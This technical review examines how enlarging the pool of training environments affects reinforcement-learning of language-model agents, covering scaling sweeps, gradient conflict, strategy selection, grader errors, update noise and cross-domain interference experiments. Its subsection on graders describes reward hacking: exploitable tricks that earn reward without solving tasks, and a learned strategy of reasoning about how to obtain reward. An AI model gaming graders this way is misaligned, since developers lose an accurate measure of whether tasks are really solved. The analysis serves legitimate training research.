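*ENVFACTORY* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared training on 50, 75 and 85 environments, using supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with GRPO. Scores on a benchmark of multi-turn tool calls rose with each increase for models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. With all 85 environments, they reached 28.4%, 48.5% and 49.0%, up from 16.8%, 33.5% and 41.3% before training. Supervised fine-tuning alone produced 56–72% of each gain. The experiment repeated both stages for each number of environments, so it can't separate the effect of additional environments on each stage.

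Xu and colleagues also tested models that other groups had trained in more environments. At both 4 and 8 billion parameters, the model from *Agent World Model*, trained in 526 environments, scored lower on multi-turn tool calls than their own model, trained in 85. The 8-billion-parameter version scored only one point higher than the untrained model on that benchmark, and slightly lower on average across all four benchmarks. Performance can therefore improve as one group adds environments and still fall short of what another group achieves with far fewer. Xu and colleagues had an interest in their own model doing well, but the gap suggests that the quality of environments and tasks matters at least as much as their number.

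*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) generated 191 environments, using 140 for supervised fine-tuning and the other 51 for reinforcement learning. It varied the number of environments only in the supervised stage. A 4-billion-parameter model improved most between 0 and 20 environments and more slowly after that. Because each smaller set was drawn from the same collection of recorded attempts, fewer environments also meant fewer examples. The curve measures the effect of imitation, so it provides little evidence about whether reinforcement learning benefits from a larger pool.

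Jing, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents*, made existing environments harder instead of adding more, for example by requiring extra steps before a file becomes available. Fine-tuning on attempts from the harder versions gave scores 7 to 15 points higher than fine-tuning on the same number of attempts from ordinary environments. If the newer environments in a growing pool are also harder, part of the improvement from adding them may come from their difficulty rather than their number.

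### The gain from a tenfold increase

The sweeps cover very different ranges, so a common unit helps in comparing them. If a score rises from S₁ to S₂ while the pool grows from N₁ to N₂ environments, the gain per tenfold increase is:

(S₂ − S₁) / log₁₀(N₂ / N₁)

A doubling is about 0.30 of a tenfold increase, so a gain of 2.3 points from one doubling corresponds to 7.6 points per tenfold.

| Sweep | Environments | Training | Total training | Gain per tenfold |
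|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 1 to 256 | Reinforcement learning | Fixed | Graph only |
| Sancaktar and colleagues | 1 and 4 | Reinforcement learning | Fixed | Graph only |
| He and colleagues | 64 to 512 | Reinforcement learning | Fixed | 7.6 points, then 2.7, then 1.0 |
| *Agent-World* | 10 to 1,978 | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Unclear | At most 8.8 points |
| Xu and colleagues | 50 to 85 | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Unclear | Graph only |
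| Song and colleagues (*EnvScaler*) | 70 to 140 | Imitation | Grows with the pool | 8 to 10 points |

The figure for *Agent-World* is an upper limit because it is calculated as if the first 10 environments had no effect and the 198-fold increase that followed produced the whole 20.1-point rise. The figure for *EnvScaler* comes from a separate experiment, where the model scored 32.0 or 32.5% after training on half of the environments and 34.9% after training on all 140. Points on different benchmarks aren't equivalent, so the table can't be used to rank the methods.

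Xu and colleagues see diminishing returns in their sweep because going from 75 to 85 environments helped less than going from 50 to 75. But the first step was much larger. If every tenfold increase in environments brought the same gain, the first step would still bring about 3.2 times the gain of the second. The sweep also covers less than one doubling, which is too narrow a range to show the shape of the curve.

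### Why these results differ from the peak and decline

The most obvious difference is that all these experiments used text, while Zhu and colleagues used images. This may explain the different results, since in their own comparison of six environments, joint training reduced performance more with images than with text. No one has yet tested this directly by running a large sweep with the same environments in both forms.

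The studies differ just as much in total training. The runs by He and colleagues used 256,000 samples each, 33 times the fixed budget of Zhu and colleagues. Even with 256 environments, that gave each one 1,000 samples, compared with about 45 in the full visual pool. This difference could explain why performance rose under the fixed budget of He and colleagues and stayed flat under that of Zhu and colleagues, but it doesn't explain the steep fall under the expanded budget. None of the three reinforcement-learning studies with fixed totals tested an expanded budget, so their results don't directly contradict that fall.

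Filtering and difficulty control probably help larger pools too. *Agent-World* keeps a task only if an agent solves it in at least two of five attempts. *EnvScaler* discards environments whose tools work incorrectly in more than 15% of test calls. Both rules make it more likely that the model can learn from an added environment. Supervised fine-tuning has a similar effect, because a model that has seen successful attempts is less likely to fail every rollout, which would leave GRPO with no gradient.

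He and colleagues did find a peak and decline when they changed the mix of environments in a pool, not its size. They kept the total number constant and replaced real environments with synthetic ones. Performance eventually fell, and with about nine synthetic environments for each real one, it was 5% below the level with real environments alone. A developer who runs out of real environments and adds synthetic ones could see a similar fall and wrongly attribute it to the number of environments.

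Similarity between training and testing may also matter, though the evidence is mixed. The tool-use sweeps train and test on the same general activity, which is choosing a tool, filling in its parameters and reading the result. Almost any added environment gives more practice at that, while the visual environments have less in common. But a close match in subject doesn't seem necessary. In *EnvScaler*, Song and colleagues trained one model on the half of their environments most similar to the benchmark and another on the least similar half, and the two did almost equally well. They measured similarity by topic and tool descriptions, so both halves still taught the same basic activity.

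Finally, some sweeps could have missed a peak. The held-out score in the visual experiment was highest at 60 environments. Zeng and colleagues tested 16 and 256 but nothing between, so their results would still show a rise if performance peaked at 60 and then fell only part of the way back. *Agent-World* has a similar gap between 10 and 100, although a continuing decline would have shown up at its larger sizes. In contrast, He and colleagues doubled the pool at each step and found no decline up to 512 environments. Among these experiments, theirs is the best evidence that a decline isn't inevitable, at least for text environments that differ mainly in how their tools behave.

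### Whether falling curves go unpublished

Most of the rising curves appear in papers that introduce a new way to produce environments, where a rise shows that the product is useful and a decline would suggest that users need less of it. Researchers' expectations also favor reports of rising curves. *SPADE* (2026) describes a growing consensus that scaling environments, rather than algorithms, is the next frontier for training agents. A researcher who shares that view and sees a decline may suspect a bug, fix the pool and publish only the later result. Companies have even less reason to publish a failed expansion.

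Zhu and colleagues had the opposite incentive, because their new method for choosing a smaller pool is most valuable if larger pools give disappointing results.

There is no direct evidence that anyone has withheld a falling curve. Some sweeps end early, such as the one in *Agent World Model*, which describes a pool of 1,000 environments but stops its curve at 526. Cost could easily explain that. Researchers also publish some unwelcome results. *Agent World Model* reports that training on 10 environments did harm, and Sancaktar and colleagues report an early plateau on real programming problems. But neither result threatened its paper's main claim, because the first made larger pools look better and the second made synthetic problems look more useful. The number of published rising curves is therefore weak evidence that most expansions succeed.

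## Theory: how adding environments can lower performance

At least five mechanisms could make a model perform worse as its pool of environments grows. Each environment may get too little training, gradients from different environments may conflict, the model may learn to favour the wrong strategy, graders may give wrong rewards, or updates may become too noisy. Each mechanism responds differently to longer training, larger batches and better graders, so experiments that vary these can tell the mechanisms apart.

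### Too little practice in each environment

Zhu and colleagues fix the total number of samples, so each environment gets 384 in a pool of 20 but only 48 in a pool of 160.

How much this hurts depends on how quickly the model learns in each environment. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a learning curve for GRPO on a single task with an accurate grader. If s is the probability of a right answer and η is the learning rate, then s grows at the rate

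ds/dt = η [s(1 − s)]^(3/2)

At a success rate of 2%, learning is about 46 times slower than at 50%, because the model rarely produces a right answer to learn from.

Suppose every environment starts at 2%, and 384 samples are just enough to reach 50%. Solving the equation for smaller amounts of practice gives these success rates:

| Environments | Samples in each | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
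| 20 | 384 | 50% |
| 40 | 192 | 6.8% |
| 80 | 96 | 3.4% |
| 160 | 48 | 2.6% |

Half the practice brings only a tenth of the improvement, since most of the training goes into getting past the slow start. The example assumes that practice in one environment doesn't help in the others. If it does, the loss is smaller.

Increasing the sample budget in proportion to the number of environments should fix this problem. With 256 samples per environment, the model in the example reaches about 12% whether the pool has 20 environments or 160. If dilution were the only mechanism, scores on familiar environments would depend only on the number of samples in each, so 40 environments with 15,360 total samples would do as well as 20 with 7,680.

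Adding environments can raise or lower held-out scores, because the model gets less practice in each environment but sees more variety. The score can therefore peak at an intermediate pool size even if dilution is the only harm. A larger total budget should then move the peak towards larger pools.

Dilution could explain why performance improved when Zhu and colleagues gave the full pool a larger budget. It does not explain why performance fell on the 20 reference environments, because those got the same amount of practice in every run.

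### Gradients that conflict

An update combines the gradients of many tasks, so a step that helps most of them can harm a few. To see how pool size affects this, take one task from each of N environments and give them equal weight. If g_i is the gradient of task i, the update moves the parameters a small distance ε along the average gradient:

G = (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_N) / N

To a first approximation, the expected reward on task j changes by ε times the dot product of g_j and G. If every gradient has length 1, the dot product of two gradients is their cosine similarity, and the change is

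ΔJ_j = ε [1/N + ((N − 1)/N) c]

where c is the average cosine between task j and the other tasks. The 1/N comes from the task's own gradient and shrinks as the pool grows. The rest comes from all the other tasks and approaches c.

Suppose c is −0.01, so the other gradients are on average about half a degree past a right angle to the task's own. With 20 environments, the bracket is 0.05 − 0.0095, or 0.0405, so the task improves. With 160, it is 0.00625 − 0.00994, or −0.0037, so the task gets worse. The bracket changes sign at 101 environments.

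A very slight conflict can therefore do harm if it is spread across a large pool, even though a single strong conflict can't. If one of the other 159 gradients has a cosine of −0.3 with task j and the rest are at right angles to it, the bracket is still positive, at 0.7/160. Zhu and colleagues found strongly opposed pairs among six environments, but that doesn't show whether the average cosine in their full pool was negative.

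The same small step can't lower the average reward over all the training tasks, because averaging ΔJ_j over every task gives ε times the dot product of G with itself, which is never negative. This also limits how widespread a conflict can be. In a pool of 160, the average of c over all tasks can't be below −1/159, or about −0.0063, so c can be −0.01 for some tasks only if it is higher for others.

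The measured effect of adding environments therefore depends heavily on the evaluation set. The 20 reference environments of Zhu and colleagues are a small part of their larger pools, so success on them can fall while the average over the whole pool rises. A held-out task contributes no gradient to training, so its change is ε times its average cosine with the training tasks. Adding environments lowers that change only if the new gradients align less well with the held-out task than the old ones did.

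More training doesn't solve the problem. Under an expanded budget, the number of updates grows in proportion to N. If the gradients kept the same directions throughout, the total change in task j would be proportional to

N × [1/N + ((N − 1)/N) c] = 1 + (N − 1)c

With c at −0.01, this is 0.81 for 20 environments and −0.59 for 160. Each task now gets the full benefit of its own practice, but the harm from the others grows with the pool. If the tasks agree slightly instead, with c at +0.01, the total rises from 1.19 for 20 environments to 2.59 for 160. Small differences in how much environments help or harm each other could explain why some published curves rise and others fall.

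These formulas assume small steps and exact gradients. In a real run, gradients change direction as the model learns, and a step that is too large can lower even the average. The guarantee about the average also requires equal weights. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a task with a 2% success rate gets about 3.6 times the weight of one with a 50% success rate. The update then increases a weighted average, while the ordinary average can fall.

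### Learning to prefer the wrong strategy

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains gains and losses on new tasks by the strategies that training encourages. (This is a different group from the one that wrote *IsoCompute Playbook*.) In the paper's theory, a model first picks a strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebra, from a fixed list and then carries it out. Each task has a set of valid strategies, and training makes the model more likely to pick them.

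This preference carries over to a new task to the extent that the model represents the two tasks similarly. Each task x has a list of numbers φ(x), its features. The overlap between a new task x′ and training task x_i is

w_i = ⟨φ(x′), φ(x_i)⟩ / ‖φ(x_i)‖²

The model gives each strategy a score, and the strategy's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Training can change the scores only along the features of the training tasks. The change in a strategy's score on the new task is therefore the sum of its changes on the training tasks, each multiplied by the overlap. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product, which is the first part of the theorem:

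π_t(z | x′) ∝ π_0(z | x′) × ∏_i [π_t(z | x_i) / π_0(z | x_i)]^(w_i)

Here π_0 and π_t are the probabilities of strategy z before training and at time t. If training doubles a strategy's probability on one task, and that task's overlap with the new one is 0.5, the strategy's weight on the new task grows by a factor of √2.

The second part of the theorem concerns the end of training. Cheng and colleagues include a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they work out what happens as that penalty approaches zero. Define a strategy's support as the sum of the overlaps w_i over all training tasks on which it is valid. Only the strategies with the most support survive on the new task, and they keep their original proportions. The chance of choosing a valid strategy is then

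π_0(surviving and valid) / π_0(surviving)

To see how this can produce a peak, suppose a model has three equally likely strategies, A, B and C, and can carry out each one perfectly. The target task needs C. Every training environment has the same overlap with the target, and a developer adds four of them in turn:

| Latest environment rewards | Support for A | Support for B | Support for C | Target success, vanishing penalty | Target success, fixed penalty |
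|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 33% |
| A and C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 42% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1/2 | 47% |
| A | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 26% |

The last column uses a formula from the proof for a fixed penalty. Each unit of support multiplies a strategy's weight by a constant, here e (about 2.72). Success still peaks with two environments, but the changes are more gradual and C never disappears completely.

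The decline in this example comes from what the added environments reward. The graders are correct, and the model solves every training task. In the vanishing-penalty case, adding two more environments that reward only C would bring target success back to 1. Adding the same four environments in another order would move the peak but leave the final result unchanged.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The features must stay fixed during training, and features of different training tasks must be orthogonal, although the analysis extends to any linearly independent features. The model must also have enough parameters to fit every training task and must train in very small steps until it converges. Predicting success on the target also requires assuming that training doesn't change how well the model carries out each strategy on the target. Language models do change their internal representations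 during training, so the theorem is more useful for understanding what can happen than for calculating real scores.

Under these assumptions, the model can't get worse at the exact tasks it trains on, but it can get worse at new tasks from a familiar environment. These overlap heavily with that environment's training tasks, yet the model can still adopt a competing strategy on them if enough other environments reward it. The theory therefore explains a fall in held-out scores more easily than the fall on the 20 reference environments.

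Cheng and colleagues found some evidence that training shifts a model's choice of strategy. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics and collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three strategies, and the trained model used only one of them in all 16 answers. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used strategies that were missing from the original model's 16 answers. Some of these strategies may have been too rare to appear in such a small sample.

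Mathematics training had mixed effects on other tasks, which is consistent with the theory. The model's success on a puzzle called BoxNet rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, but scores on some other tasks fell. These experiments didn't increase the number of environment types in steps, so they don't test the predicted peak in performance.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) reaches a related conclusion using equations that track how training on one prompt changes the probability of whole attempts at another. A correct strategy that doesn't generalize well can lose probability, and the model then concentrates on strategies that generalize well.

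### Graders that reward wrong answers

Suppose a grader accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The gap between them is

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

The gap is 1 with a perfect grader, so the errors multiply it by 1 − a − b. If the grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the gap is 0.7.

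GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which errors also change. If the model is right with probability s, its average reward is q = a + (1 − a − b)s. Rad and colleagues show that the difference between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is

(1 − a − b) / √(q(1 − q))

The same error rates do more damage on hard tasks:

| True success rate | Advantage gap, perfect grader | Advantage gap, faulty grader | Share remaining |
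|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.14 | 1.71 | 24% |
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.58 | 47% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |

When correct answers are rare, most of the answers that an unreliable grader passes are wrong. If a developer adds harder environments with equally unreliable graders, learning is therefore likely to be especially slow in those environments.

If the errors are random and a + b is below 1, the model learns more slowly but eventually reaches the same level. At exactly 1, rewards carry no information about which answers are right. Above 1, the model learns to give wrong answers. Rad and colleagues confirmed this boundary by adding random errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python.

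Real graders seldom accept wrong answers more often than right ones. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), models trained with naturally weak software tests did not cross this boundary, and wrong answers that passed the tests did not become more common.

Errors that a model can learn to exploit are more dangerous, because a, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, rises during training. Suppose that at the start, 2% of a model's answers are right and 5% are wrong but use a trick that the grader always accepts. The grader accepts every right answer and rejects all other wrong ones. It therefore accepts only 5.1% of wrong answers, and the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers is large, at 0.95. But the trick earns the same reward as a right answer and is more than twice as common.

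In the theoretical model of Rad and colleagues, when several right answers compete, the one that was most likely at the start eventually takes over. Because the update depends only on rewards, a trick that earns reward without solving the task should also take over if it starts out most likely. Measured reward would then approach 100% while true success fell to zero. The reward gap would also shrink to zero, leaving the model being trained with no signal from which to recover.

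Experiments show a similar difference between random and exploitable errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found that random errors only delayed learning in an arithmetic task. When the grader accepted near misses, by about step 50 almost every wrong answer was passing, and learning stalled. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on grader errors, concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

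A larger pool is more likely to contain an environment with an exploitable grader. If 1% of environments have such a grader, a random pool of 20 has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a pool of 160 has an 80% chance. But a single faulty environment has little weight in a large pool, so the damage is limited to that environment unless the same exploit works in others.

A trick that works on many graders is reinforced in each environment where it succeeds, as strategy A was in the earlier example. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study one such strategy, reasoning about how to get reward. With enough variety in training, this strategy can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first. Useful habits that work in many environments, such as checking one's work, should benefit from variety in the same way. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a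 way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help test these predictions in real models.

### Updates that are too noisy

The calculation for conflicting gradients used the exact average over all environments, but a real update estimates that average from a limited number of rollouts. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, argue that performance can plateau when updates are too large given the noise in this estimate. They studied proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm on which GRPO builds.

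They illustrate the idea with a simple problem, which is to find the lowest point of a bowl in 50 dimensions by repeatedly stepping downhill. Each measurement of the slope contains random noise. With a step size of α, every step multiplies the distance to the bottom in each dimension by 1 − 2α and adds an error proportional to α. The process stops improving when the two effects balance. With the noise level that Beukman and colleagues chose, the average squared distance from the bottom settles at

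D² = 9α / (4(1 − α))

For a step size of 0.9, D is 4.5, and for 0.1 it is 0.5. The steps are still large at this point, but they keep overshooting the bottom in random directions. A step size of 0.003 would bring D down to 0.08 given enough steps, but the demonstration's 300 steps are too few.

PPO behaved much the same way when Beukman and colleagues trained an agent to control simulated robots with 512 different bodies. With overly large updates, performance levelled off early. When they reduced the update size partway through training, the agent started improving again and reached the same higher level as with smaller updates from the start. Increasing the update size had the reverse effect. Because changing the update size could both produce and remove the plateau, this is strong evidence that overly large updates caused it.

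They then trained agents in Kinetix, a collection of automatically generated physics puzzles. With the standard settings, performance levelled off within ten billion interactions and then began to decline. With more than a million environments running in parallel, it kept improving up to a trillion interactions. More parallel environments add data to each update, which reduces noise, and in PPO they also make the updates effectively smaller.

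These parallel copies all draw puzzles from the same source, so the result gives little evidence about the effect of enlarging the collection. Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, also found that more copies made PPO more stable in Atari games. They caution that too many could produce conflicting learning signals.

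Applying this analysis to a growing pool of environment types is an inference, but a short calculation shows why noise might increase. Suppose the gradients of N environments all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Their average is the signal, and its squared length is 1/N. If each update uses B environments drawn at random, the average squared error from sampling is (1 − 1/N)/B.

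With 128 draws per update, the signal is 6.7 times the noise in a pool of 20 environments but only 0.8 times the noise in a pool of 160. Restoring the 6.7 ratio in the larger pool would take about 1,070 draws per update. Random variation between rollouts of the same task would add noise in both cases.

An expanded budget doesn't help if it only adds more updates of the same kind. Beukman and colleagues found that longer runs did best when they used more data for a given amount of change in the model's behaviour. If Zhu and colleagues kept the batch size and learning rate constant in longer runs, noise could have contributed to the fall in their expanded-budget scores.

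These findings may not carry over to language models. Beukman and colleagues tested only tasks with dense rewards, where the agent gets frequent feedback and small changes in behaviour lead to small changes in reward. Many language-model tasks give a single pass or fail at the end. A direct test would keep the pool and the total number of samples fixed and compare small batches with large ones. Drawing equally from every environment in each update would also help, because it removes the noise from selecting environments at random.

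### Telling the mechanisms apart

Several of these mechanisms can make performance peak and then decline, and more than one may operate at once, so that pattern alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Changing one condition at a time and checking whether performance recovers is more informative.

| Mechanism | Effect of giving every environment the same practice | Other signs to look for | What should restore performance |
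|---|---|---|---|
| Too little practice | The decline on familiar environments disappears | Scores on familiar environments depend on samples per environment | A longer run |
| Conflicting gradients | The decline can become steeper | Some tasks get worse while the average over all training tasks rises | Removing or reweighting the conflicting environments |
| Wrong strategy | The decline on new tasks remains | Training tasks stay solved, but the strategy the new task needs becomes rare | Adding environments that reward the missing strategy |
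| Random grader errors | Learning is slower but performance doesn't decline | Hard tasks suffer most | A longer run or a more accurate grader |
| Exploitable grader errors | The decline remains or gets worse | Measured reward rises while true success stalls or falls | Repairing the grader, ideally before training |
| Noisy updates | The decline remains if batch and update sizes don't change | Updates stay large but scores stop improving | Larger batches or smaller updates with the same pool |

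## Experiments on interference between tasks

Researchers can test for conflict between tasks by training one model on a single task and another on several, then comparing them. They have done this with up to six broad kinds of task, such as mathematics and coding. Training on one task usually has little effect on others, and gains outnumber losses, but a few combinations seriously reduce performance. The outcome seems to depend more on which tasks are combined than on how many there are.

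### Five domains together and apart

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares joint training with separate training in five domains. The researchers first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 14 million examples. They then used GRPO to train five specialists for 400 updates each, and a sixth model on all five datasets at once for 1,000 updates. These are the scores on one benchmark from each domain:

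| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Specialist in that domain | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 51.3 | 70.4 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 55.9 | 65.0 | 63.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 53.6 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 38.4 | 59.5 | 61.2 |
| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 60.7 |

The mixed model averaged 61.2 over all nine benchmarks, while the specialists, each tested on its own domain, averaged 60.2. The mixed model was clearly worse only at coding. It also trained on fewer samples in each domain. If its batches were proportional to the sizes of the datasets, it trained on about 32,000 mathematics samples, compared with 51,200 for the mathematics specialist.

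An average can hide losses on individual problems, so the researchers compared the two models on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with 64 attempts at each. They report that mixed training helped on 16 problems, hurt on 11 and made no difference on 3, but the success rates they publish give 12, 9 and 9. Many of the changes are only one or two points, and by a rough calculation only four gains and three losses exceed twice the sampling error. Those four gains, of 21 to 50 points, are large enough to account for the mixed model's whole advantage.

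Mixed training did lower scores on one test outside the benchmarks, in which the researchers asked each model to judge its own reasoning. The average score was 83.3 before reinforcement learning and 58.1 after mixed training, while the tool-use specialist scored 91.1. The scoring program counted unreadable verdicts as rejections, so part of the drop may come from bad formatting rather than bad judgement.

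Model merging avoids conflict during training by combining finished specialists. Averaging the parameters of five specialists keeps only a fifth of what each one learned, and it scored 53.7. Ties-merging discards small changes, picks one direction of change for each parameter and averages only the specialists that agree with it. It scored 61.0. In a third method, distillation, a new model makes its own attempts at the tasks and learns to imitate the relevant specialist on them. It scored 61.6. None of these clearly beats the mixed model's 61.2, which suggests that conflict during mixed training did little harm. Mixed training took 58% of the GPU time needed to train the specialists and distill them.

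### One domain after another

Performance losses are easier to find when a model trains on domains in sequence. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics and open-ended chat in both orders. They found two problems, which they call forgetting and rigidity.

Forgetting is a loss of performance in the earlier domain. It was worse when chat came first. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters ended with an average chat score of −0.1 after chat and then mathematics, compared with 31.0 after the reverse order. (One of the chat benchmarks allows negative scores.)

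Rigidity is a failure to learn the later domain fully. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics and then chat scored 9.6 points lower on chat than a model trained on chat alone. In the reverse order, the shortfall in mathematics was only 1.3 points. Cai and colleagues attribute this to entropy, the randomness in the model's choice of words. Mathematics training lowers entropy, so the model then explores fewer kinds of chat response.

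Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on coding, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its mathematics score fell from 66.5 after the mathematics stage to 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing. Its coding score fell by only about two points over the same stages. A short return to mathematics training raised the mathematics score to 66.0 with little effect on the other domains, so the model had not permanently lost the ability.

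Training on tasks in sequence does not always hurt performance. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic and coding. Reinforcement learning in one domain lowered the score in another in only one of 12 pairings, by 0.4 points. Training on all four in sequence also did better than training on a mixture of them. Supervised fine-tuning in sequence, by contrast, cut the logic score from 31% to 9%. The experiments used LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters, which may have limited how much one stage could disturb another.

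*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* explains the lack of damage by the directions of the parameter changes, which were almost exactly at right angles for different domains. But Ding and colleagues also found that the gradients for mathematics and question answering were nearly at right angles over the whole model, and mathematics still lost 6.6 points. They explain this with an expression for the damage to an earlier task:

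damage = g · δ + ½ κ ‖δ‖²

Here δ is the change in the parameters during later training, g is the slope of the earlier task's loss before that change, and κ is the average curvature of the loss along δ. A model that has finished learning mathematics is close to a minimum of the mathematics loss, so g is near zero. The first term is then nearly zero, but later training still raises the loss if it moves the parameters in a direction of high curvature.

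To test this account, Ding and colleagues undid selected parts of the question-answering update without further training. Undoing 1.3% of the update recovered 20% of the lost mathematics accuracy, while undoing a random 1.3% recovered none. Undoing a broader 9.8% recovered 57%. They trained only once in each setting, so the small differences mean little, but the large drop in mathematics accuracy and its quick recovery are harder to dismiss.

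Gradient cosines are therefore an unreliable guide to interference. In a more direct test, *One Step, One Lead* (2026) found that the gradients of two tasks pointed in broadly the same direction in 9 of 16 trials, but that an update could still do substantial damage in those trials. This weakens the case for choosing environments by gradient cosine, the method used in the visual experiment.

### Gradients of unequal size

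Even when tasks don't conflict, one with a large gradient can dominate the update. Wu, Samanta and colleagues trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO, sampling equally from every task (*Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, 2025). In a mixture of coding, mathematics, financial questions and a number puzzle, the squared length of the coding gradient was up to 15 times that of the mathematics gradient. In a mixture of three mathematics datasets, the squared length of the gradient for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that of the others.

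If the three mathematics gradients are at right angles, and the arithmetic gradient has 33 times the squared length of each of the others, it accounts for 33/35, or 94%, of the squared length of their sum. Arithmetic also had the least left to learn, and its reward improved the least in the second half of training. Over the same period, coding improved less than most of the tasks trained with it, despite its large gradient.

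Wu and colleagues tested whether tasks with larger gradients deserve more training by sampling those tasks more often. Average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, by up to 3.7 points. Reward, prompt length and response length didn't explain the differences in gradient size. The size of the advantages correlated with gradient size within a task but not between tasks.

Conflict between tasks can also do more harm when their gradients differ in length. If the gradients are equally long, a single conflicting task can't outweigh another task's own contribution to the update. But a gradient whose squared length is 33 times larger is about 5.7 times longer. If its cosine with the smaller gradient is −0.3, it sets the smaller task back 1.7 times as much as that task's own gradient advances it. One badly matched environment could then harm many others, even in a large pool.

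### Gradient surgery

Gradient surgery changes conflicting gradients before adding them together. Suppose task 1 has the gradient (3, 0) and task 2 has the smaller gradient (−0.6, 0.8). Their plain sum is (2.4, 0.8). Its dot product with task 2's gradient is −0.8, so the update makes task 2 worse. Surgery works as follows:

1. Take the dot product of the two gradients. Here it is −1.8, and a negative value means a conflict.
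2. Remove from the first gradient the part that opposes the second, using g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂. This gives (1.92, 1.44), which is at right angles to g₂.
3. Do the same to the second gradient, using the original g₁. This gives (0, 0.8).
4. Add the two results to get the update (1.92, 2.24).

The new update has a positive dot product with both original gradients, so a small enough step improves both tasks. If the two gradients had been equally long, surgery would have lengthened the update without changing its direction, so the protection surgery gives matters most when the gradients differ in length.

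With more tasks, the algorithm compares each gradient with all the others in random order. Cai and colleagues carry out these steps separately within each module of the network, such as the attention block of one layer, because two tasks may conflict in one module and agree in another. These are the average scores over 11 benchmarks when they trained on mathematics and chat together:

| Method | Llama, 8B | Qwen, 7B |
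|---|---|---|
| Plain mixing | 25.9 | 40.4 |
| Surgery on the whole gradient | 30.1 | 44.2 |
| Surgery within each module | 30.2 | 44.9 |

Modular surgery scored 4.3 and 4.5 points higher than plain mixing, but nearly all of that gain came from the surgery, not the division into modules. The division mattered more with three domains, where Llama scored 27.3 with plain mixing, 30.3 with whole-gradient surgery and 32.6 with modular surgery.

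The gain is also uneven across benchmarks. On Qwen, 3.0 points of the 4.5-point average gain come from a single chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, which rose from 26.2 to 59.3. Mathematics scores barely changed on either model.

The method would be hard to apply to a large pool. It needs a separate gradient for each environment, and 170 environments form 14,365 pairs to compare in every module. An update with 128 tasks couldn't include one from each environment, and a gradient from a single task would be very noisy.

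### Transfer between agent environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, come closer to the question of environment pools. They trained agents in five text environments with different actions and rules: WebShop (online shopping), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items), ALFWorld (household chores) and BabyAI (moving around a grid). The table shows how many points a 7-billion-parameter model gained or lost in each environment after training in only one:

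| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

Scores in unfamiliar environments rose by an average of 3.4 points, but 5 of the 20 cross-environment effects were losses. The gain from SearchQA to WebShop makes sense because both require good search queries. Xi and colleagues attribute the large loss on WebShop after BabyAI training to the agent's learned dependence on the list of available actions that BabyAI supplies. However, this explanation doesn't account for why the same training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

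They then trained the 7-billion-parameter model in one environment and then another, covering every ordered pair. The second stage lowered the score in the first environment by only 2.0 points on average. The largest drop was 9.3 points, in TextCraft after training in SearchQA.

Training order had larger effects on environments outside the pair. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave scores 15.6 points higher on TextCraft and 10.0 points higher on ALFWorld than the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that starting with the easier environment helps. But the same order scored 10.7 points lower on WebShop, so that explanation doesn't fit all of their results.

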